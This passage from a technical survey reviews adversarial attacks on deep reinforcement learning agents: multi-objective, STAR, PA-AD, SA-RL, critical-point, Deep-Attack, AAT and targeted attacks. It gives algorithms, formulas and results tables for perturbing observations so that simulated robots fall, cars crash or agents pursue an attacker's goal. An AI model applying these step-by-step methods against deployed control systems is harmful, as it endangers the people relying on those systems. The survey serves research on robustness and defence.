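The weak strike does not have the highest score at any weight w, although no other policy dominates it. Its score is 9w − 4, which is above 0 only when w is greater than 4/9. At those weights, the timed strikes score more than 21. At lower weights, not attacking scores higher than the weak strike.

A weighted sum can select only points on the convex hull, which is the outer edge of a plot of the four policies' damage against their cost. The weak strike lies inside this hull. A straight line from no attack to the timed strikes passes through a damage of 24 at a cost of 4, but the weak strike has a damage of only 5 at that cost. Osika and colleagues distinguish the hull from the full front for the same reason.

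Missing the weak strike hurts the attacker only if the cost limit applies to every episode. If the limit applies only to the average cost, the attacker can use the timed strikes in 40% of episodes and do nothing in the rest. The average cost is then 4 and the average damage 24, which is much better than the weak strike. But if the cost must stay below 5 in all episodes, this mixture breaks the limit in 40% of them, and the weak strike is the most damaging policy available.

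An attacker with a hard limit should therefore maximize damage within that limit instead of searching for a weight. Lin and colleagues stated their original problem this way, with at most Γ attacks per episode.

### Four tasks and their Pareto fronts

García and colleagues used a multi-objective learning algorithm to draw Pareto fronts for four tasks: a grid world, cart-pole, Breakout and mountain car, in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They report that the goals of high damage and low cost conflict. Someone defending an agent can use a front to see, for example, how much damage an attacker can do at low cost and how much the cost rises with a little more damage, whereas a single attack with a single threshold gives only one point.

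A front produced by a learning algorithm contains only the policies the algorithm found, so it may make an agent look safer than it is. Such fronts can fall well short of those found by other methods. Osika and colleagues tested three multi-objective learning methods on a model of dams on the Nile, with four objectives covering irrigation, water levels and hydropower. They measured each set of solutions by its hypervolume, the size of the region between the solutions and a fixed reference point. The best of the three reached 68% of the hypervolume of a specialized water-management method, and the worst about 1%. That problem, with four objectives and continuous actions, is much harder than choosing among seven options in a grid world, but attacks on large control systems may be closer to it.

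### Strikes that only pay off later

A threshold rule judges each step separately, while a learning attacker can accept a poor strike now because it makes a better one possible. The robot in the corridor, which an attacker can push over the edge only after sending it to the balcony, shows the difference. Suppose each strike costs 1 and w = 0.5:

| Attack | Return lost | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
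| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scrape the wall | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Balcony only | 0.5 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Balcony, then over the edge | 20 | 2 | 9 |

Judged on its own, the strike that sends the robot to the balcony isn't worth its cost. But a learning attacker learns that having the victim on the balcony is valuable, and this raises the value of the strike.

In their experiments, Majadas and colleagues similarly observed that the multi-objective attack drew victims off their usual paths and into parts of the environment they rarely visited.

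The attacker also learns which perturbation to use. It can choose a small one where that is enough and a large one only where necessary. The other three attacks in the 2024 tests picked their perturbations at random, so any advantage of the multi-objective attack in those tests could come from its choice of perturbation as well as from its timing.

### What the attacker needs

With a fixed list of perturbations, the attacker does not need the victim's gradients, but it does need many practice episodes against the victim or a good copy, and a way to measure the victim's reward. If the copy behaves differently, the attacker may learn sequences that fail on the real victim. The strategically timed and Q-value attacks need access to the victim's network or its outputs, but can start without such training.

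The attacker also has to define cost. Counting perturbations treats large and small ones alike. Measuring their size requires a sensible scale, because the same numerical change can be small for one variable and large for another. In mountain car, Majadas and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.025 in both position and velocity, which is about 1.4% of the track's length but 36% of the car's top speed.

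Neither measure may be right for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. The detector caught the low-cost version of the attack about as often as the high-damage version, which suggests that the attacker was reducing a cost the detector did not measure.

### STAR, which chooses what to perturb

*State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) also trains an attacker with two aims, but defines them differently. Its method, STAR, is designed to keep perturbations small on features that matter little and to spread the victim's visits over a wider range of states. Zhang and colleagues expect the victim to perform worse in unfamiliar states.

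The method's motivating example is a simulated four-wheeled robot that must reach a goal without hitting hazards. When a perturbation was spread evenly over all its sensor readings, the robot wandered slightly but reached the goal. When the same perturbation budget was concentrated on readings from the front, the robot ran into hazards and never reached the goal.

STAR learns where to concentrate. At every step, the attacker computes

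δ = ε × M_soft(s) × sign(∇ₛJ)

This is FGSM with an extra factor for each feature. A neural network produces a mask M(s), which is 1 for features it treats as critical and 0 for the rest. The soft mask is

M_soft = βM + (1 − β)(1 − M),

where β is a constant between 0 and 1. With β = 0.75, for example, critical features change by 0.75ε and the others by 0.25ε. The gradient, which the attacker computes after adding a little random noise to the observation, sets only the direction of each change.

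The multi-objective attacker can reduce how much it perturbs by skipping steps, while STAR perturbs every observation but changes some features less than others. STAR is a white-box attack because it needs the victim's gradients.

The mask network learns to minimize the victim's discounted reward plus a constant α times the sum of two entropies. One entropy measures how random the perturbation is in a given state, and the other measures how random the victim's action is under attack. Like w, α fixes the balance before training, so each training run produces one attack rather than a Pareto front.

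### Weaknesses in the theory behind STAR

Zhang, Duan and colleagues derive the entropy terms from mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. They argue that closely linking perturbations, states and actions drives the victim away from its usual states. But neither entropy counts the states the victim visits. An attack that held a robot in one spot and always made it take the same action could score well on both.

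Theorems also support the two aims by giving a necessary and a sufficient condition for a successful attack. Both conditions use the sum of the changes in the actions' probabilities. This sum is always zero, because the probabilities add up to 1 before and after the attack. For example, if an attack changes the probabilities of two actions from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.7, the changes are −0.6 and +0.6.

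Every attack therefore meets the necessary condition as written. The sufficient condition generally holds only for an attack that leaves the victim's action probabilities unchanged, and such an attack does no harm. The theorems give no reason to prefer hidden or dispersed attacks, so the support for STAR comes from its experiments.

### STAR's results on two walking robots

The victims were simulated versions of two four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal, trained with PPO to run forward without wasting energy. An episode ended after 400 control steps (four seconds), or earlier if the robot fell. The perturbation budget ε was 0.025 for Aliengo and 0.1 for ANYmal. DI²-FGSM is a multi-step version of FGSM that randomly transforms the input before computing each gradient.

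The table gives averages over 20 episodes. The fall rate is the number of falls divided by the number of control steps.

| Attack | Aliengo, reward per step | Aliengo, fall rate | ANYmal, reward per step | ANYmal, fall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.941 | 0.464% | 1.141 | 0.025% |
| Random noise | 0.927 | 0.491% | 1.128 | 0.029% |
| FGSM | 0.819 | 0.779% | 0.947 | 0.330% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.701 | 1.172% | 0.804 | 0.595% |
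| DI²-FGSM, 20 steps | 0.674 | 1.225% | 0.782 | 0.620% |
| STAR | 0.622 | 1.420% | 0.714 | 0.746% |

STAR did the most damage on both robots. It lowered Aliengo's reward by 33.9%, compared with 28.4% for DI²-FGSM. On ANYmal, the reductions were 37.4% and 31.5%. The paper's figures for ANYmal, 45.4% and 38.2%, are higher because they use Aliengo's unattacked reward as the baseline instead of ANYmal's. STAR also slowed Aliengo from 3.78 to 3.27 metres per second and ANYmal from 3.97 to 3.05.

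The lead over DI²-FGSM is clearer on ANYmal than on Aliengo, where the difference in reward was 0.052 and the standard deviation between episodes was about 0.08 for each attack.

The learned mask concentrated on the robot's body orientation and front legs, and its pattern repeated, possibly in rhythm with the robot's steps. DI²-FGSM spread its changes more evenly. The mask's pattern supports the idea that some features are better targets than others, and that the best targets change during a stride.

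How much each part of STAR contributed is less clear. Zhang, Duan and colleagues compared it with random noise and with gradient methods from work on classifiers, none of which learned from the victim's long-term reward. STAR's advantage could come from that learning, from the mask or from the entropy terms. They varied ε but did not remove the parts one at a time. They measured reward, speed and falls, which do not show whether the victim visited a wider range of states or whether a detector would have missed the attack.

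## Attackers that plan ahead or are trained

The multi-objective attacker learns from practice episodes, but it chooses from a short list of fixed perturbations. The attacker in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Russo and Proutiere, 2019) can show the victim any observation within a distance ε of the true state, and it learns which observations do the most harm over a whole episode.

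### Why a fixed victim gives the attacker a decision process

As in the multi-objective attack, the victim's policy π is fixed and becomes part of the attacker's environment. Suppose the victim also chooses each action from the current observation alone. The attacker's own "action" in state s can now be any permitted observation s̄, so its transition function is

T̄(s, s̄, s′) = Σ_a π(a|s̄) T(s, a, s′)

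The expected reward is again the victim's with its sign reversed:

R̄(s, s̄) = −Σ_a π(a|s̄) R(s, a)

Neither formula depends on anything before the current step, so the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process. This process has an optimal policy that needs only the current state, and that policy is the most damaging attack possible within the budget. If the victim keeps learning or has a memory, its response depends on more than s̄, and the attacker must include the victim's memory in the state.

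An attacker with a different aim can change the reward R̄ and keep the rest of the setup. Russo and Proutiere suggest a reward proportional to the square of the victim's action, which would train the attacker to make a machine waste energy.

An attacker who knows the victim's policy, the environment's dynamics and the rewards can compute an optimal attack with standard planning methods. Otherwise, the attacker can use reinforcement learning to learn one from the states and rewards that follow each perturbation.

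### The Bellman equation for the strongest attacker

Zhang and colleagues gave the problem a general form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds one item to the usual model: a set B(s) of the observations that the attacker may show the victim in state s. In most experiments, B(s) contains everything within an l-infinity distance of ε. The victim's value under the strongest attack, Ṽ, satisfies

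Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ_a π(a|ŝ) Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)]

This is a Bellman equation, which defines each state's value in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. To solve it, the attacker starts with any guess for Ṽ and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. When γ is below 1, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the process converges.

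The robot in the corridor shows what the repetition adds. It earns 10 by walking to the exit, 9 by scraping the wall and 9.5 by visiting the balcony first, but an attacker can push it off the balcony for a return of −10. Starting from the values without an attack, and with γ = 1, the rounds give:

| Round | Ṽ(corridor) | Ṽ(balcony) |
|---|---|---|
| Start (no attack) | 10 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 9 | −10 |
| 2 | −10 | −10 |

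In round 1, the attacker's best option in the corridor is to make the robot scrape the wall, because the balcony still has its undisturbed value of 9.5. In round 2, the calculation for the corridor uses the balcony's new value, and the attacker sends the robot to the balcony instead. The worst-action attack of Pattanaik and colleagues is the first round of this calculation, which the optimal attacker carries through to the end.

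Such an attack can work without neural networks. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, describes a grid world in which the victim's policy is an exact table. The attacker can only shift the victim's observed position by one cell, but this is enough to keep the victim from its goal and repeatedly lead it into a trap. The paper gives the victim's return as minus infinity, which is correct for an undiscounted sum. With the paper's discount factor of 0.9 and a penalty of 1 per visit, the discounted return cannot fall below −10.

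A policy that ignores its observations is immune to these attacks. In a three-state task constructed by Zhang and colleagues, the policy that is best without an attacker earns nothing when the attacker swaps the observations, because it then chooses wrongly in every state. A policy that ignores them and acts at random still earns some reward.

### Smooth policies and a limit on the damage

Russo and Proutiere also derived an upper limit on the harm that any attack can do. It uses the total variation distance between two sets of action probabilities, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. A change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.2), for example, is a distance of 0.1. Let α be the largest distance that a permitted perturbation can cause in any state. The value lost in any state is then at most

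2α / (1 − γ) × (R_max + γV_max),

where R_max and V_max are the largest absolute reward and value. In a smooth policy, similar observations lead to similar action probabilities. If the distance between the probabilities is never more than L times the distance between the observations, α is at most Lε, so a smaller L means a lower limit on the damage. Zhang and colleagues proved a similar result independently of any particular training method.

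The limit is loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, values lie between −100 and 100, so no attack can lower the victim's value by more than 200. With V_max at 100, the formula gives a limit of 20,000α, which is below 200 only if α is below 0.01. For a DQN agent, α is 1 if a perturbation can change its top action in even one state. So smoothness can guarantee resistance, but a policy that lacks it is not necessarily easy to attack.

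The experiments are consistent with the theory but don't test it closely. At ε = 0.07, Russo and Proutiere's attack lowered the victim's performance by 30% in mountain car with discrete actions and by 13% in the version with continuous actions. The continuous-action victim used DDPG, which tends to produce smooth policies. That could explain the smaller drop, but so could the differences in actions and rewards between the two versions.

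### Training the attacker

The attacker has one possible action for each permitted observation, which is too many for DQN because it needs one network output per action. Russo and Proutiere instead used DDPG, which outputs a perturbation directly, and added a final layer that shortens any perturbation longer than ε. They trained each attacker at ε = 0.05 and tested it at other values of ε by changing only this layer.

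In mountain car with discrete actions, the victim's mean return was −103.4 without an attack. A gradient attack lowered it to −134.6, and the trained attacker lowered it to −163.2. The trained attacker did slightly better, at −173.6, when it used the victim's gradients to decide which perturbations to try during training. The standard deviations were large, between 30 and 35 for all three attacks.

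Images are much harder because they have so many features. In Pong, Russo and Proutiere avoided this problem by describing the screen with four numbers, two for the ball's position and one for each paddle. The attacker could change one of these numbers by one pixel, for example by drawing a paddle one pixel too high. After 500 training episodes, the attacker had reduced the victim's score from the maximum to nearly the minimum. These changes would survive conversion to 8-bit images, unlike many of the perturbations that Huang and colleagues used. The method depends on someone knowing which features matter and how to redraw the image.

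The follow-up to Zhang and colleagues' work trained attackers without such a summary. Its method, which later papers call SA-RL, repeats these steps:

1. The attacker's network receives the true state and outputs a change to each feature.
2. The attacker cuts every change back to the range from −ε to ε and adds it to the observation.
3. The victim acts on the result, and the attacker records the victim's reward with its sign reversed.
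4. After a batch of steps, the attacker updates its network with PPO.

Like the multi-objective attacker, it needs many practice runs and the victim's rewards, but no gradients.

### PA-AD, which searches in the space of policies

In an Atari game, SA-RL has to learn how to change each of thousands of pixels, although the victim has at most 18 actions. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) takes advantage of this difference with a two-part attack called PA-AD. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, chooses how the victim's action probabilities should change. An "actor" then finds a perturbation that produces the change, using optimization rather than reinforcement learning.

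When the victim samples its actions from a probability distribution, the director outputs a direction d with one number per action. The numbers add up to 0, because any probability that one action gains must come from the others. With three actions, for example, the direction (−1, 0, 1) means moving probability from the first action to the third. The actor then looks for the permitted observation that moves the probabilities as far as possible in that direction.

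When the victim's action probabilities in one state move along a straight line, its value only rises or only falls, so the attacker loses nothing by pushing as far as possible. Sun, Zheng and colleagues prove that some optimal attack always lies on the outer boundary of the policies that the attacker can produce. The director therefore only has to choose a direction, and the actor determines how far to push.

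If the victim always takes its highest-scoring action, the director chooses a target action. The actor then looks for an observation that raises the network's score for that action as far as possible above the next highest. For continuous actions, the director chooses a target such as a set of joint torques, and the actor brings the victim's output as close to that target as possible.

Sun, Zheng and colleagues prove that a perfect director working with a perfect actor produces the most damaging attack. In practice, the actor solves its problem approximately and the director learns from a limited number of episodes, so the theorem does not cover the trained attack.

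PA-AD was clearly the strongest attack in environments with large observations. The table gives mean returns over 1,000 episodes in Atari games, with l-infinity budgets between 0.0002 and 0.0005. "Momentum" is a multi-step version of Huang and colleagues' attack, and "worst action" is Pattanaik and colleagues' attack, which needs Q-values.

| Game and victim | No attack | Huang and colleagues | Momentum | Worst action | SA-RL | PA-AD |
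|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 21 | −10 | −14 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 46,278 | 17,012 | 15,823 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway, DQN | 34 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest, DQN | 10,650 | 3,820 | 2,337 | 6,468 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Breakout, A2C | 356 | 86 | 74 | – | 353 | 44 |
| Pong, A2C | 20 | −4 | −11 | – | 20 | −13 |

SA-RL trained for as many steps as PA-AD but hardly did better than random noise. PA-AD reduced two of the DQN agents to the lowest possible score. On Seaquest and on Pong with A2C, its lead over the momentum attack was well within the variation between episodes. All these budgets allow changes of at most about an eighth of a brightness level, so converting the images to 8 bits would remove them.

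SA-RL worked much better on simulated robots, whose observations have 11 to 111 features. The victims in the next table are PPO agents, and each figure is a mean over 50 episodes. The critic attack follows the gradient of the victim's value estimate.

| Task (features) | ε | No attack | Critic | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (11) | 0.075 | 3,167 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
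| Walker2d (17) | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah (17) | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant (111) | 0.15 | 5,687 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Robust Sarsa brought HalfCheetah and Ant almost to a standstill, while SA-RL made them run backwards and earn negative returns. PA-AD did the most damage in three of the four tasks, and SA-RL did the most in the fourth, HalfCheetah. PA-AD's lead was wide on Ant, which has the largest observations.

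The comparison is uneven because PA-AD uses the victim's network and SA-RL does not. Sun, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend SA-RL for black-box attacks when observations are small. They report that when the attacker has access to the network, PA-AD trains faster and depends less on its settings.

Qiaoben and colleagues also separate planning from perturbing. They first train a "deceptive policy" to earn as little reward as possible, then perturb what the victim observes so that the victim's action probabilities match the deceptive policy's. The first stage does not involve the victim, so the deceptive policy may choose actions that no permitted perturbation can make the victim take. PA-AD's director interacts with the actor and the victim during training, so it learns which changes to the victim's actions are possible.

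### The critical point attack, which simulates short sequences

SA-RL and PA-AD perturb every step. Sun and colleagues, a different group, proposed two attacks that plan which steps to perturb, aiming to do as much damage as possible with very few perturbations.

The first is the critical point attack. The attacker trains a model to predict the next state from the current state and action. At each step of an episode, it then does the following:

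1. It simulates the next M steps without an attack.
2. It lists every sequence of N wrong actions that it could force on the victim, and simulates each one. After the N forced actions, the victim acts normally until step M.
3. It compares the danger at the end of each simulation with the danger at the end of the undisturbed one.
4. If the difference exceeds a threshold Δ, it forces that sequence on the victim. Otherwise it waits and repeats the process at the next step.

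In TORCS, Sun and colleagues measured danger by the car's distance from the centre of the road and set N = 1 and M = 3. The attacker tried 200 steering angles at every step. In one example, no angle was dangerous enough at step 36, but at step 64 the model predicted that one wrong turn would put the car in serious danger by step 67. In a test on recorded trajectories, the model predicted the critical moments with 81.5% accuracy.

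The number of simulations grows quickly with N. Two forced steering angles would give 40,000 sequences and three would give 8 million. Sun and colleagues needed only one or two forced actions, because a single bad turn can crash a car and two wrong moves can make a paddle miss the ball.

The attack also needs a good measure of danger. Sun and colleagues tried the predicted reward, but the predictions became inaccurate over several steps, so they wrote a separate measure for each task. For Pong and Breakout, they multiplied the distance between the ball and the paddle by the probability that the ball was heading for the victim's side. The prediction model took the game's memory contents as input instead of its images, and was trained on about 20 million frames.

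The rule has two weaknesses. It uses the absolute difference in danger, so a sequence that made the victim much safer would also count as an attack opportunity. This should rarely matter with a competent driver, who is seldom in danger. The published algorithm also forces the first sequence that exceeds the threshold, although the text describes choosing the most damaging one.

### The antagonist attack, which learns when to strike

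The antagonist attack replaces the simulations and the measure of danger with a trained network. The network receives the current state and outputs a number p and a target action. If p is above 0.5, the attacker perturbs the observation so that the victim takes the target action. The attacker can attack at most N times per episode, and its reward is the negative of the victim's.

Both attacks create their perturbations with the Carlini–Wagner method. The table compares the number of strikes that Sun and colleagues needed to make the victim fail:

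| Task | Strategically timed | Critical point | Antagonist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Breakout | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| TORCS | About 80 | 1 | – |
| Hopper | – | – | 1 |
| Inverted pendulum | – | – | 2 |
| Walker2d | – | – | 3 |
| HalfCheetah | – | – | 5 |

The Atari figures for the antagonist are per life, so an attacker would need more strikes to ruin a whole game. The low numbers for Hopper and the pendulum make sense because one fall ends the episode and forfeits all later reward. HalfCheetah episodes do not end with a fall, which may be why the attack there needed five strikes.

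How much an attacker must change depends on the size of each perturbation as well as the number of strikes. Sun and colleagues did not fix a perturbation budget, and assumed that the Carlini–Wagner method could always produce the target action. Producing it every time may require a large perturbation in some states.

The antagonist's network also receives only the state of the game as input, without the number of strikes remaining. With a limit of N strikes, the best decision depends on that number, because an attacker with one left should wait for a better moment than an attacker with five. The network cannot make this adjustment. Adding the number of remaining strikes to its input would make the problem a proper Markov decision process again.

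### Deep-Attack, which rewards success and restraint together

Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a DQN attacker with just two options, to attack or to wait. An existing method such as FGSM or PGD supplies the perturbation. Like the multi-objective attacker, it pursues both damage and a low attack rate, but with a fixed balance between them. Its reward is the average of two parts:

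- the share of strikes so far that changed the victim's action, minus the attack rate so far
- the return lost so far, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns.

Li and colleagues describe three attacks on Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. The attacks left the victim with similar returns of −9.4, −8.7 and −11.4, but their attack rates were 56%, 15% and 4%. The combined score separates them clearly, at 0.58, 0.78 and 0.86.

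With PGD perturbations, the attacks scored as follows:

| Game | Uniform | Strategically timed | Deep-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Seaquest | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Boxing | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Fishing Derby | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Deep-Attack had an advantage in this comparison because it trained on the same score that Li and colleagues used to judge it. The "uniform" attack in the table seems to strike at random steps, since Li and colleagues describe it as following a uniform distribution. It cannot be an attack on every step, because a 100% attack rate would limit the first part of its score to at most 0 and the average to at most 0.5.

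The Carlini–Wagner method did badly in these tests. On Pong, Deep-Attack scored 0.15 with it and 0.98 with PGD. Li and colleagues suggest that the method's very small perturbations made it harder for the attacker to learn. The result conflicts with the assumption that this method always changes the victim's action.

A learned schedule may be useless in another task. An attacker trained on Seaquest scored 0.81 there and 0.04 on Pong. The attacker trained on Pong scored between 0.47 and 0.64 on the other four games. These scores do not show that its timing transferred, because a successful attack on every step would score about 0.5.

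### Perturbations that depend on earlier steps

The attackers described so far choose each perturbation based on the current state. The advantage-based adversarial transformer (AAT) of He and colleagues also uses the preceding states, actions and perturbations. A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences and learns which earlier items matter for the next output. AAT processes this history in several windows of different lengths, so it can disrupt the next action while also following a longer plan.

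AAT learns from recorded attacks, many of which may have been poor. To pick out the good parts, He and colleagues estimate the advantage A of each perturbation, which is how much more damage it leads to than is typical in the same situation. They then scale it to

Ã = A / (1 + λ|A|),

where λ is a positive constant. With λ = 1, an advantage of 0.1 becomes 0.09 and an advantage of 10 becomes 0.91. Small values barely change, while large ones, which are often estimation errors, cannot exceed 1. During an attack, a second network predicts the highest advantage available in the current state, and the transformer generates a perturbation to match.

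The table gives mean returns in Breakout over ten runs. TSGE and AdvRL-GAN are two other attackers trained with reinforcement learning. The black-box attackers were trained against a substitute agent.

| Attack | DQN, white-box | PPO, white-box | DQN, black-box | PPO, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 355.8 | 426.6 | 355.8 | 426.6 |
| FGSM | 34.3 | 40.6 | 118.3 | 130.3 |
| Strategically timed | 57.7 | 44.4 | 68.3 | 69.2 |
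| PA-AD | 46.4 | 65.7 | 98.5 | 99.9 |
| AdvRL-GAN | 32.4 | 38.2 | 40.6 | 48.2 |
| TSGE | 6.4 | 34.3 | 43.7 | 89.4 |
| AAT | 6.6 | 6.9 | 28.3 | 20.2 |

AAT did the most damage in three of the four columns and tied with TSGE in the fourth. Its lead is largest against PPO. He et al. report an average advantage of about 3% over earlier reward-based attacks, so Breakout seems to be one of AAT's better tasks.

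They attribute the gains to the link between successive perturbations. In theory, however, the best attacker should need only the current state if the victim has no memory and what happens next in the environment doesn't depend on earlier states. AAT's use of history can make a good attack easier to learn, or make up for information missing from a single observation, but it cannot raise the maximum damage. If AAT beats an attacker without memory under those conditions, that attacker had not learned the best attack available to it.

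### Why measured damage is a lower bound

The damage a trained attacker does is a lower bound on the worst-case damage within the same budget, because training may not find the strongest attack. The worst-case damage may be much higher, and the published results contain several signs of such a gap.

Simpler attacks sometimes do more damage than trained ones. The SA-RL paper puts "optimal" in quotation marks when describing its own attack, because a trained network only approximates the optimal solution. Against a Walker2d agent with a memory, SA-RL reduced the return to 1,523, while robust Sarsa reduced it to 1,259. In He and colleagues' Breakout tests, FGSM did more damage than PA-AD to all four white-box victims. Sun, Zheng and colleagues had found the opposite in the same game, with returns of 86 under the one-step attack and 44 under PA-AD. The two papers used different norms and victims,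 and a trained attacker's performance also depends on how well it is tuned.

A stronger attacker can also show that an agent is less robust than earlier tests suggested. An Ant agent trained to resist attacks kept a return of 2,511 under SA-RL, but PA-AD reduced it to −1,296 with the same budget.

Researchers can narrow the gap by training many attackers and keeping the best. The SA-RL experiments used between 100 and 200 attackers with different settings for each victim. This makes a test more thorough, but the lowest of many noisy average returns tends to be a little too low. In the Walker2d test of the ordinary PPO agent, returns had a standard deviation of about 516 across episodes, so a mean over 50 episodes has a standard error of about 73. Testing the selected attacker again on fresh episodes would remove this bias.

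A real attacker would find it hard to practise this much unnoticed. Sun and colleagues trained their antagonists on simulated robots for 8 million frames. If each frame is one step of about 4 milliseconds, that is roughly nine hours of continuous operation, during which the attacker would repeatedly make the robot fail. Practising on a copy avoids this but weakens the attack. In Breakout, practising on a substitute instead of the victim raised the victim's return under AAT from 6.6 to 28.3 for DQN and from 6.9 to 20.2 for PPO, though both agents still scored less than a tenth of normal.

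## Attacks that lead the agent to a chosen state or behaviour

An attacker may want the victim to behave in a particular way, regardless of the effect on its return. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that an attacker slows down at one crossing to cause congestion, or steers towards a particular shop. The attacker has to specify the target state or behaviour and then find perturbations that lead the victim to it. All the attacks below are on victims that have finished training, unlike attacks that teach a victim a target policy while it learns.

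### The enchanting attack

Lin and colleagues designed the enchanting attack to bring the victim from its current state to a chosen target state in H steps. The attacker plans a sequence of actions as if it controlled the victim directly, then perturbs the observations so that the victim carries out the plan.

To plan, the attacker needs to predict what each sequence of actions would lead to. Lin and colleagues trained a video prediction model, a neural network that takes the current frame and a list of actions and predicts a future frame. The target is also a frame, so the attacker can score a sequence by the l2 distance between the predicted frame and the target. At every step, the attacker does the following:

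1. It samples 2,000 action sequences of length H.
2. It predicts where each sequence would lead and ranks the sequences by their distance from the target.
3. It keeps the best 400 and refits the sampling probabilities to them, so that actions common among the best sequences become more likely in the next sample.
4. After five rounds, it takes the sequence that ends closest to the target as its plan.
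5. It uses the Carlini–Wagner method to perturb the observation so that the victim takes the first action of the plan.
6. It waits for the new state and plans again from there.

A game with six actions has about 10³¹ possible action sequences of 40 steps, and the attacker examines 10,000 of them per plan. The attacker plans again at every step, so it can recover when the victim takes the wrong action or the prediction was inaccurate. It can train the prediction model without any information about the victim, but it needs the victim's network to compute the perturbations.

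Lin and colleagues tested the attack on DQN and A3C agents in five Atari games. They chose the targets at random to avoid favouring easy ones. For each target, they let the agent play up to a certain point, saved the game, took H random actions and recorded the resulting state. They then restored the saved game, launched the attack and counted it as a success if the final frame was within a fixed distance of the target frame. They repeated this from ten starting points in the episode, with H between 1 and 120.

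For horizons under 40 steps, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Qbert. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where several enemies appear at random, which made the video predictions less accurate. The target frame also shows the enemies in particular positions, which the attacker can influence only through the victim's actions.

The 70% figure is hard to interpret because Lin and colleagues do not report how often an undisturbed agent would have ended up equally close to the target. Distance between images is also a rough measure of success, because the ball in Pong covers only a few pixels and two frames can be close even if the ball is in different places. A state that random actions can reach may also be much easier to bring about than the crash or collision a real attacker might want.

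### Making the victim serve another reward

*Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (Tretschk, Oh and Fritz, 2018) lets the attacker specify a reward instead of a state. This is more general, since an attacker who wants a particular state can define a reward for reaching it.

The attacker places a second network, g, in front of the victim's network to turn each observation x into a perturbation g(x), so the victim's Q-values become Q(x + g(x), a). The attacker trains the two networks as a single DQN on the attacker's reward, but updates only g. This requires white-box access during training, because the gradients pass through the victim's network. During the attack, computing each perturbation takes one pass through g and no planning.

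The victims were eight DQN agents that played Pong well. The attacker earned a point whenever the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's side, whether or not the opponent returned it. Without an attack, the agents accidentally collected about 100 of these points in 40,000 frames. Under attack, they collected far more, and about as many as agents trained from scratch for that reward.

The perturbations were limited to an l2 norm of about 2.8, roughly 17 times the l2 budget that Huang and colleagues' formula gives at ε = 0.001. Tretschk and colleagues describe them as visible but too faint to disturb a human player. Larger limits gave less consistent results, possibly because training became unstable.

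Tretschk and colleagues compared the trained network g with a two-part attack, in which a separate DQN trained on the attacker's reward chose an action and FGSM tried to make the victim take it. Against the five victims they had trained themselves, FGSM succeeded 86% to 95% of the time, and the two attacks earned similar rewards. Against three victims from OpenAI, which had been trained for longer and on a different exploration schedule, FGSM succeeded only 49% to 61% of the time, and g did clearly better. The separate DQN chooses actions as if the victim will always take them, while g is trained on what the victim actually does.

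### Making the victim copy another policy

In *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2019), the target is a complete policy. The attacker runs this policy alongside the victim and perturbs the observation so that the victim takes the action the policy would take. The attacker changes only the newest frame, not the victim's memory.

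The victim was a DQN agent, and the policy to copy came from Rainbow, a method that combines several improvements to DQN and usually scores higher. In Space Invaders, perturbations of about 1.5 brightness levels out of 255 raised the victim's return almost to Rainbow's. The victim's returns were highest when more than 95% of its actions matched Rainbow's. The attack needed several gradient steps because FGSM, which takes only one, was too imprecise to make the victim copy Rainbow, although a single step was enough to ruin the agent's play when any wrong action would do.

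Two agents trained on the same game may often choose the same actions without an attack, so a 95% match is weaker evidence that the attacker controls the victim. Hussenot and colleagues also attacked a DQN with random weights. With an ε of 5 in Space Invaders and 10 in the platform game HERO, the DQN scored as well as Rainbow. It had learned nothing about either game, so all the skill came from the attacker.

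Hussenot and colleagues also prepared one fixed mask for each action. They collected 25 episodes from the victim and 25 from Rainbow, then searched for each action's mask, which had to make the victim choose that action whatever the frame showed. During the search, they added random noise to the earlier frames, because those frames would contain other masks in the attack. The attacker then only had to look up Rainbow's choice and add the matching mask.

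More than 95% of the victim's actions again matched, and its return was as high as Rainbow's in Space Invaders. The masks were easier to see. One changed some pixels by up to 75 brightness levels but left most of the image almost unchanged.

### RAT, which learns the target from preferences

Some behaviours are easy to recognize but hard to write down as a reward or a policy. Bai, Liu and colleagues, in *RAT* (2025), have the attacker compare pairs of short recordings and state which is closer to the desired behaviour. A reward model r̂ learns from these answers. It predicts that the attacker will prefer recording σ₀ to σ₁ with probability

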